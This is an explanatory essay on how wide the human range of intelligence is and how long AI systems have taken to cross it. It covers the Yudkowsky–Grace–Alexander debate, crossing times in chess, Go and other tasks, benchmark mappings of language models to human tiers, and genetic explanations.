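# Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse: how wide is the human range of intelligence?

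## What puzzle did Scott Alexander set out?

In August 2017 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* on his site Slate Star Codex. The essay is about the human range of intelligence, meaning the span of ability on a task from a weak or beginner human to the best human, and how quickly artificial intelligence will cross it. Alexander had been persuaded by two writers whose arguments conflicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for years that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, had collected the histories of programs that play chess, Go and other games, and found that they took decades to cross the human range.

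The disagreement is about crossing time, the calendar time between the first AI system at the bottom of the human range on a task and the first one above its top. Suppose a government plans to act once machines match an ordinary adult. If the crossing takes decades, officials will have many years to study such machines before any outdoes the best humans, but if it takes a day, they will have too little time to act.

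### Yudkowsky's chart

Yudkowsky used to draw a line on the board when he lectured about an "intelligence explosion", and his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* presents several versions of it, none with a unit. The everyday version has only the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. He wrote that people see only this stretch because they deal socially only with other people. In the version he preferred, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are close together near the left, with the idiot and Einstein side by side, and the line continues far to the right of them all. He contrasted this with a scale that the researcher Carl Shulman had noticed among academics who talked about transhumanism, the project of enhancing people beyond present human limits. That scale places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, Einstein and a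 "transhuman" at even intervals from left to right.

Yudkowsky put the idiot next to Einstein because of their shared anatomy. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky called "engine tweaks", but they were not comparable to the differences between the idiot and a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky (2006) had given an evolutionary argument for this in a draft of his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each one, independently of the others. Then only (1/2)^10 of the population, or one individual in 1,024, has all ten. Natural selection can hardly favour a gene whose benefit depends on nine others that are rarely all present. A complex adaptation therefore evolves only when its parts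 are already close to universal in the species, and the remaining differences between people must be comparatively simple. In the same chapter he described the whole range from village idiot to Einstein as "a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the chart at the Singularity Summit in 2006 and disagreed. By Yudkowsky's account, he said, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read about Jupiter Brains, computers the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and he thought of the right side of the scale as the place for things like that. He admitted that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. He did not report Hofstadter's reasons, so the exchange alone does little to settle where Einstein belongs on the scale.

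A reader soon commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared, that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by the same test the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny too. This is a good point, whether or not the reader meant it as an objection. A list of shared brain parts cannot show that the idiot is closer to Einstein than to the chimp. That claim has to rest on the evolutionary argument, which limits only the kind of difference that can exist between two people, not how much a small difference affects what they can do.

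### Two kinds of distance

Another reader, Anna Salamon, asked what the line was supposed to measure. If it measures the design effort needed to build each mind, she wrote, the step from chimp to human is obviously immense compared with any step between humans, because evolution took so much longer to make it. The comparison is less obvious if the line measures what each mind can accomplish in solving problems or inventing technology, especially if one looks at absolute differences rather than ratios.

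The rest of this report uses her distinction between design distance and performance distance. Design distance is how much two minds differ in structure, or how much work it takes to turn one into the other. Performance distance is how far apart they score on a task. Two minds can be close in design but far apart in performance, like a working radio and the same model with a loose wire.

The reply on Overcoming Bias, evidently Yudkowsky's, granted that these are different scales but predicted that the two graphs would diverge less than the readers supposed. He had two complaints about measuring accomplishment. First, anyone can manufacture a huge gap by choosing a slanted scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. Second, accomplishments depend on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins is locked in an asylum and the other is free to do physics and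 write letters, the free one will look vastly more intelligent. He wanted to plot the thing inside the head that produces accomplishments. His argument works well against counting a person's discoveries, but less well against scores on a fixed task under fixed conditions, which Grace went on to use.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence as a whole has no fixed score. They say general ability covers so many goals and environments that any single number for it depends on arbitrary weights, and different, equally plausible weights could give a very different number. If they are right, the gap in general performance between the idiot and Einstein has no definite size, and Hofstadter and Yudkowsky had no fact to disagree about until they picked a task.

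In competitive games there is a good measure. The Elo rating is a score for players in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Suppose A leads by 400 points. The exponent is then −1, and E_A = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91: over a hundred games A should collect about 91 points. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. A lead of 2,000 points, which is roughly what separates a chess beginner from a world champion, gives a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Elo measures performance distance only. The 400 points between two strong players and the 400 points between two weak ones predict the same match result, and they may take a programmer very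 different amounts of work to gain.

### From distance to time

People have used Yudkowsky's chart to support three claims. The design claim is that humans differ little from one another in the structure of their brains. The headroom claim is that minds far above Einstein are possible. The speed claim is that AI will get from the idiot's level to Einstein's quickly. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued for the design and headroom claims but gave no timetable. The speed claim was still part of his outlook, and in 2025 he conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the idiot's level to Einstein's.

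The headroom claim doesn't support the speed claim. If intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, progress need not stop when machines reach his level, but they could still take a century to get there.

The design claim looks more promising, because a short distance ought to take a short time. It does so only at a given speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote down the missing quantity in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in an equation that the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

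rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant over a stretch of length D, the time to cover it is D × recalcitrance / optimization power. A short stretch takes little time to cover only if recalcitrance is not unusually high there.

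It is also unclear which D to use. The design claim is about two finished human brains, but AI developers start with a program that happens to perform as well as the idiot and have to turn it into one that performs as well as Einstein. The speed claim therefore also has to assume that the work of improving the program is proportional to the small structural difference between the two brains.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, attacked that premise with a story about cars. Someone owns a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than any in the yard, and concludes that once it reaches two miles an hour it will soon be very fast. But a slow rocket car is slow because a part, perhaps the fuel tank, is broken. It already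 contains nearly all the design work for a fast car, so an afternoon of tinkering will fix it. The home-made car contains none of that work, and Grace estimated that it would need closer to two centuries. In her terms, the smartest humans may just be better instances of the design that all humans share. As an extreme case, she noted that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines passed the level of a dead person long ago without then racing past the living.

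The story shows that the resemblance between human brains does not guarantee that a machine will be easy to improve at around the human level. The speed claim could still be true, because a machine might be easy to improve at that level for other reasons, such as responding well to more computing power.

Alexander had put numbers on this premise in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers. The FAQ describes an imaginary scale with the village idiot at 60, the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. On that scale, computers that gain two points a year need seventy years to get from the idiot to Einstein. Alexander called the scale ridiculous from an evolutionary point of view. By his figures, evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps and about five million from chimps to humans, while the step from an average human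 to Einstein took no evolutionary work, only random variation. So he redrew the scale with chimps at 60, the idiot at 90, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100. At the same two points a year, computers now reach the idiot in 2050 and Einstein in 2055. Alexander spaced the points by the work that evolution did, then had engineers advance along them at a constant pace, as though steps that were easy for evolution must also be easy for engineers.

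He was writing about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Crossing time covers only the progress within the human range, while takeoff continues past the top of it. Writers have defined fast and slow takeoff differently. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes wrote that the scenarios Yudkowsky had advocated usually took "days, weeks, maybe months". In the later Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander described Yudkowsky as expecting anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point, and certainly not decades. Roughly, in the older debate, "fast" meant hours to months and "slow" meant years or more.

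### The conflict with the record

Alexander began his 2017 essay with the speed claim. Forecasters tend to imagine AI at the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's view, he wrote, a machine that reached the mouse and chimp levels on those dates might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. He offered this as a reason to distrust the even spacing, not as a forecast. He said that the gap between mouse and chimp is far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein on any objective measure, and he listed evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure and "performance on various tasks". The last item does not belong with the others, because they bear on design distance, whereas the answer for performance was in doubt.

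Alexander had found the argument very convincing when he first heard it, and had thought the history of Go supported it. He quoted his account of that history from his *Superintelligence FAQ*. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won NT$250,000 for beating an eleven-year-old child with an eleven-stone handicap in the program's favour (extra pieces that the weaker side places on the board before play starts). As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles, by four games to one. The FAQ added fifty years to each date to model AI in general, with a machine about as able as a young child in 2047, still short of a smart adult in late 2065, and far beyond Einstein in 2066.

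The Go passage contains two crossing times, and they support different sides of the debate. Programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the greatest players in about six months, but that covers only the top of the human range, since nearly everyone who plays Go is weaker than any professional. Programs took nineteen years to go from losing to children without a large handicap to beating Lee Sedol, which is slow compared with the days and weeks under debate.

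Grace had looked at the longer stretch, and in more games. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* measures performance and development effort separately, much as Salamon had, and concludes that the human range of performance is large compared with the range below it. Chess programs, for instance, took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion. Alexander called Grace's page "overall very convincing" and agreed that in many fields computers had taken decades to get from mediocre human play to the best.

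He did not give up the design claim, which is logically compatible with the record because it concerns design distance, while the record concerns performance and time. The record contradicts the premise that linked the two. Dropping that premise removes the contradiction but leaves a puzzle. If the brains of a dunce and a genius are so nearly the same, why have machines needed decades to get from the dunce's performance to the genius's? Alexander considered four explanations, ranging from harmful mutations to the possibility that the human range really is enormous. He leaned towards the enormous range, mainly because he had trouble thinking of anything else that would account for the data.

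## How long have AI systems taken to cross the human range?

The longest record comes from chess. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the human range runs from 800 Elo points, a typical beginner's rating, to 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first complete chess program, the Bernstein program of 1957, played at about 800. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above both Carlsen's later record and Garry Kasparov's 2851, the best human rating at the time. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining 2,102 points, or about 43 a year. By the Elo formula, a player with a 43-point lead should score about 56% of the points, so at a steady pace each year's best program would have been only slightly stronger than the last.

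Chess programs kept improving at nearly the same average pace after they passed the best human players. By July 2020 the best program had 3558 points, a gain of 656 in 14 years, or about 47 a year. Programs made little or no climb below the human range, because the first one that could play a whole game apparently played like a beginner.

The 1957 rating has the weakest support of these numbers. It comes from a chart in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), and AI Impacts could not find where Moravec got it. A 2002 chart by L. Stephen Coles, also without sources, shows a machine above 1000 points around 1950, which would mean the crossing took at least 56 years.

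The end date is also uncertain because the machine ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association and the human ratings from a separate pool of players. Elo ratings measure only differences between players in the same pool. If the Swedish association added 100 points to every program's rating, the predicted results between programs would stay the same, but at 43 points a year the crossing would end more than two years earlier. Ending the crossing in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, gives 40 years, although winning one match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. On any of these choices, chess programs took four or five decades to cross the human range.

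### Other games, images and diagnosis

AI Impacts put dates on crossings in several other tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | 49 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the best player | over 30 |
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961, beginner | 1994, about level with the champion | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 |
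| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below expert | 2016, expert | 10 to 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

The date when AI surpassed the best human Go players is fairly certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and that by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. The date when AI entered the human range is an informed guess, because early Go programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings.

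AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes its dates mostly from Wikipedia articles that contradict each other in places. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook took the title without ever beating him. In 2007 researchers solved the game by working out how either side can always secure at least a draw. If perfect play is the measure, draughts programs therefore had no room left to improve only 13 years after they caught up with the best human.

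In StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, AI had probably not finished crossing the human range in 2018. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the end of the crossing to that year, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about thirteenth in the year's standings. But a year later AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, still below the very best, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. How it compares with human players also depends on whether the rules let it give commands faster than a human hand can.

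In diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, the crossing covers only the top of the human range. The first algorithm, in 1996, detected 88% of diseased eyes and cleared 84% of healthy ones. Specialists averaged 82% and 95%, so the algorithm missed fewer cases than they did but raised more false alarms. Google's algorithm matched eight specialists in late 2016. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the crossing at about ten years, though the dates Johnson gives are twenty years apart.

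ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that programs have to label, with five guesses for each picture. It is the only task in the table where progress resembled Yudkowsky's chart. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach an untrained person's level and then only three more to pass a trained person's. But the human samples were tiny. The untrained level was the median error of five people, including friends of the researchers, which was 19%. The trained level was the 5.1% error of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. People don't compete at labelling ImageNet as they do at chess, so the top of the human range may be a good deal higher.

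A reader of Grace's *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015) pointed out that a chess rating reflects both general intelligence and years of practice. If most of the 2,000 points between a beginner and a champion come from practice, we can infer little from them about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. The reader suggested holding task-specific training constant and asking how quickly machines cross the range that remains. None of the crossings in the table holds training constant. The ImageNet crossing fits the reader's suspicion, since it was short and even the trained person had practised only a little, but it is a single case.

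### Calendar time and training time

All these figures measure how long a whole field of research took, but a single program can improve much faster. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that starts with only the rules of a game.

AlphaZero's neural network begins with random settings, so its first games are nearly random. For each position, the network estimates how promising each legal move is and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its forecasts come closer to the actual result and its estimates of the moves come closer to those produced by the search. The cycle then repeats with the improved network.

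In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero crossed the entire human range in less than four hours. It overtook the best shogi (Japanese chess) program in under two hours, and in Go it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

Training took only four hours partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the same number. The speed also depended on decades of earlier work on chips, neural networks and search.

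The crossing can be timed across the whole field or within one system's training run, and which measure matters depends on the question. AlphaZero did not shorten the field's crossing time in chess, because Rybka had completed the crossing eleven years earlier. A government that hopes for warning can rely on the field's crossing time as long as developers keep producing machines at intermediate levels. But if a developer trained a system from below the human range to above its top in one run, on a task where no earlier system had come close, the only intermediate machines would be snapshots from that run, and the warning would last a few hours. AlphaZero shows that such a run is technically possible, but it doesn't show that one would come as a surprise, since people had already seen chess programs at every level for half a century.

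### The tasks that nobody charts

Readers of Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex had a different worry, that the record leaves out tasks where machines easily beat humans. alexsloat argued that people compare humans with computers only where both have a fighting chance, and nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets. Kaj Sotala pointed out that "computer" used to be a job title for a human. Machines overtook these workers so quickly that nobody graphed the machines' progress in arithmetic. Grace had already acknowledged some quick crossings in her 2015 post, including arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games.

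Another reader, Eponymous, replied that this explains why machines and people so often seem evenly matched on the tasks people compare, but not why machines take decades to cross the human range on those tasks. I think the reply is right, but the selection still distorts the record, as a commenter called Luminous Pretense noticed. At any given moment, an observer is more likely to see a long crossing under way than a short one. Suppose that crossings that take forty years and crossings that take one year begin equally often. The observer will then see forty slow crossings in progress for every fast one.

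The games therefore cannot tell us the typical crossing time over all tasks, only that crossings of several decades happen.

### Language models on a human scale

A chess program does one thing. Language models answer questions in many subjects, so they come closer to the general ability that Yudkowsky's chart was about, but it is harder to say where they stand relative to people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and fitted them to a single scale with the equation

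score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit more capable should score about 73%. Researchers fit the capabilities and difficulties to all the scores together, so they can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

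In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. The lab collected published human test scores, sorted them into tiers of expertise and entered each tier as if it were another model. It then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the three best models at each date and noted where the line met each tier.

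| Tier | Who belongs to it | Capability | Models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | specialists at PhD level | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top Performer | elite performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

If the forecast holds, models will take just under five years to get from the level of the average human, represented by a crowd worker, to that of the top performer. The domain expert is almost exactly midway between the two on the scale, and models will spend about half of that time getting from the expert's level to the top performer's.

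The top tier is also the least certain. It is based on two scores: 90% by a leading player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and 90% by a three-time olympiad gold medallist on a set of hard competition problems. The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the forecast, but this doesn't include error in the tier's position. The crossing dates imply that models gain about 0.8 units a year, so if the true top is half a unit higher or lower, the forecast date moves about seven months later or earlier.

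The order of the tiers also depends on which benchmarks the lab counted. It removed eight of the 38 because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. With those eight included, the average human ranked above the domain expert, because crowd workers had mostly taken the tests that people find easy and experts had mostly taken the hard ones. The lab also warned that a model at the expert level on these tests cannot necessarily do an expert's job.

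In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four. One number cannot describe both a person who solves visual puzzles easily but fails graduate science questions and a model that does the opposite. In the revised method every test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions. The results vary greatly from one ability to another:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models have passed every human tier, with a probability of 85% to 95% depending on the tier. The lab thought this reflected breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On one test of hazardous chemistry, experts answered 43% of the questions correctly and the best model 81%.
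- On fluid intelligence, which abstract puzzles measure, models have probably passed the average human but not the experts. The lab expects them to reach the domain expert in spring 2027 and the top performer by mid-2028.
- On agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself, the best models were just reaching the skilled generalist.

The lab made no forecast for the remaining ability, which older question-and-answer tests measure, because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

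These results need a lot of caution. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. To get a stable answer, the lab had to make assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. Those four placed people much lower on agentic tasks, so that models would soon pass every tier there, and placed the average human above the best models on abstract puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the data do not show whether models have reached the average person on those puzzles.

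### Mathematics

Mathematics can test AI systems at a much higher level than these benchmarks, because researchers can give them problems that no human has solved. In July 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The result appears in the project timeline of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

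Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

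The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and states the right theorem, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own check found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

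It is less clear how much of this achievement to credit to Claude, because Alpöge, an expert, guided it through months of repeated attempts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the proof with the more than 370 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do with little human help, and the Riemann proof is better evidence of what a strong mathematician can do with a model. Neither shows that AI is better than the best mathematicians at everything they do, because a list of solved problems leaves out those the same systems failed to solve.

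Even so, the lab's forecast for top performers now looks too late for mathematics. The lab gave Fields Medal winners as an example of top performers, and the Riemann proof came six months before the earliest date in the forecast's interval. The forecast averages over many technical subjects, so AI could easily reach that level sooner in one of them.

The sixteen months from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis cover only the top of the human range, because few people could win an olympiad medal. The closest available date for the bottom is December 2022, when the lab estimates that models passed the average human on technical tests. Counting from then, AI took about four years to get from an ordinary person's level to proofs that no mathematician had been able to find. That is less than a tenth of the time that chess programs needed, but far longer than the single day in Alexander's example.

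## Why might the human range be so wide?

Alexander took one of his four explanations from Grace's argument at AI Impacts about mutational load, the slightly harmful mutations each person carries. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Biologists call the resulting equilibrium mutation-selection balance.

Suppose that in each generation mutation breaks one in 100,000 copies of some gene, and that a broken copy cuts its carrier's number of children by 1%. Broken copies accumulate until selection removes them as fast as mutation makes them. At that point, the share of copies that are broken equals the mutation rate divided by the proportional loss of children, which is 0.00001/0.01, or one in a thousand. If 5,000 such genes matter to the brain, a person with two copies of each will carry ten broken ones on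 average, though by chance some people will carry five and others fifteen.

This calculation doesn't include the difficulty of designing a brain. People would differ in intelligence whether a better brain was easy or nearly impossible to build, so Grace concluded that we can learn little from these differences about how hard AI will be to improve. A broken gene, like the broken part in one of her slow rocket cars, makes the machine worse but isn't evidence that the machine was easy to design. Her argument is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view that people can differ only in simple ways, since a broken gene is a simple difference.

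Alexander usually likes explanations of this kind, but he thought this one left too much out. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that mutations may be the reason people differ, but that the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. The best reply is that damage can lower performance to zero, however good the original design was. AI Impacts notes that some people in comas fail at almost any cognitive task, and its impression is that other people are spread over the whole range from there to the world champion. This reply explains severe disability well, but is less convincing as an explanation of why a healthy adult might play terrible chess.

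### Genes and test scores

Genetic studies support the idea that rare mutations do more harm than good to intelligence. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used gene sequences from the UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. It found that people with more rare variants that cut a protein short had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) later found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants affect reasoning scores, and the effect was negative in all 26. A single variant typically lowered the score by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, or about 4 to 15 IQ points. But such variants are so scarce that no gene had more than 219 known carriers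 in a database of over 400,000 people.

Similar evidence comes from the top of the range. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people, most with estimated IQs above 170, with 3,253 ordinary people. It found fewer rare variants associated with very high intelligence than chance would predict.

It is less clear how much of the human range these mutations explain. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding part of the genome account for only 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance. In their own data on British children, a heavy load of the most damaging variants did 3.9 times as much harm near an IQ of 75 as near 125 at age four, but they could detect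 no such difference by sixteen.

Less than 3% of the genome codes for proteins, so most mutations fall elsewhere. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Genetic variants explained 33% of the variance in scores on a short reasoning test. Rare variants accounted for 43% of the variance that the genome explained in educational attainment, their largest share among the 34 traits studied. Their share for reasoning must be smaller, so they explain less than about 14% of the variance in those scores.

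The test was also noisy, which hides some of the genetic effect. Alexander's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that correcting for this raises the 33% to about 55%. The ceiling for rare variants rises in proportion, to just under a quarter. This agrees with *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* (Hill, Arslan and colleagues, 2018), which puts the share of rare variants at 23%, though with a standard error of about ten percentage points.

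Neither figure measures mutational load exactly. Some rare variants are harmless, some harmful variants are common because each does very little damage, and both studies left out the rarest variants. But rare mutations seem to account for a modest part of the differences between people, and common variants and upbringing for most of the rest.

Even a complete genetic account would not answer Alexander's objection. These studies measure differences in standard deviations, a unit that depends on how much people differ from one another. They can explain why one person scores two standard deviations above another, but not whether that difference is large or small compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

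### A calculator inside Minecraft

Alexander's next explanation is that human brains are badly suited to the tasks on which people compete with machines. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer to run only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. Despite the computer's speed, her calculator performs only a couple of operations a second.

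People may play chess in the same roundabout way. The brain solves hard problems of motion in milliseconds when someone catches a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. On this theory, a bad player uses almost none of the brain's power for chess, while a master has found a way to use much of it. Alexander pointed to chess masters who say they just see patterns on the board, and to children who multiply ten-digit numbers easily. Two people with nearly identical brains could then differ greatly in chess skill, and a simple program could match the weaker one because that player is hardly better than the worst possible.

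This explains why the human range in chess starts so low, but not why programs took so long to cross it. A Slate Star Codex reader called cnq7 suggested a reason. Early programs examined every sequence of moves up to some depth. If each position allows about thirty moves, looking one move further takes about thirty times as much computation. So when computers get faster by a constant factor each year, programs can search only a fixed amount deeper each year, and they improve slowly and steadily. Strong human players look at very few sequences, because they have learned from experience which moves to ignore.

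Alexander raised self-driving cars as an objection. Driving means recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do, so people should all drive about equally well and machines should cross the human range quickly. But in 2017 it seemed to him that the cars had been stuck for a while between the level of a drunk or untrained driver and that of a competent adult.

The stall did not last, since companies now run driverless taxis commercially. But a taxi service can be safer than the average driver and still be worse than the best. Crash rates are a poor guide to the top of the range, because a very careful person may drive for decades without a serious accident. The 2017 stall is also weak evidence that the range is wide, because slow progress would also make the crossing take a long time. Another reader, Kurt Dietrich, argued that engineers working on cars could not count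 on ever faster computers the way chess programmers had.

Running is a cleaner test, since human bodies certainly evolved to do it and it has a natural unit. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest people are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The psychologist David Wechsler found in 1935 that, for abilities measured in absolute units, the best of a thousand people usually beats the worst by a factor of only two or three.

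Differences in skilled intellectual work look much larger. AI Impacts cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. This fits the Minecraft theory, but there is also a simpler explanation that doesn't require any single ability to vary much. If a scientist's output depends on ability multiplied by ideas and by effort, and each varies by a factor of 2.5, then output varies by a factor of nearly 16.

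### Uneven abilities

Machines may be far above people in some parts of a task and far below in others, so that only their average performance falls within the human range. Alexander thought self-driving cars already had better reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or animals running into the road. In chess, people could still exploit particular weaknesses of computers long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and a human and a computer together could beat either alone.

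He accepted this, but found it surprising that the average of "way superhuman" and "way subhuman" should fall inside the human range so often. It is less surprising if the parts of a task improve at different times. Suppose a task has ten parts, overall performance is the average score across them, and people's averages range from 50 to 150. A machine scores 0 on each part until engineers solve it and 200 afterwards, and they solve one part every three years. After two parts its average is 40, below every human. The third part raises it to 60, the seventh to 140, and the eighth to 160, above every human. Its average is within the human range for fifteen years, though it never scores at a human level on any part.

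The example works if engineers solve the parts at well-separated times, which requires no coincidence. But it assumes that strength in one part makes up for weakness in another, which is often false. A car that cannot handle ice is dangerous in winter, however good its reflexes are. On a task like that, overall performance depends on the weakest part, so the machine looks subhuman until engineers solve the last part, and it may then cross the human range quickly.

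Current language models are uneven in the way this explanation requires. They have passed every human tier on scientific knowledge but barely match an educated non-specialist on long independent tasks. This makes the explanation more plausible for general ability than for chess, where a single measure of playing strength has risen steadily.

### Zoological IQ

Alexander favoured an explanation that combines mutational load with the idea that humans are extraordinarily far above other animals in intelligence. If the best human brain is that good, a person can be much worse than Einstein and still far better than a chimp. He imagined a "zoological IQ" scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

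Suppose an AI project starts at zero and reaches the chimp's 20 points in five years. At that pace of four points a year, it needs another 45 years to reach Einstein. Going from idiot to Einstein takes 37.5 of those years, which is close to what happened in several board games. Alexander's earlier FAQ also assumed constant progress, but there the same step took only five years because the FAQ placed the idiot much closer to Einstein.

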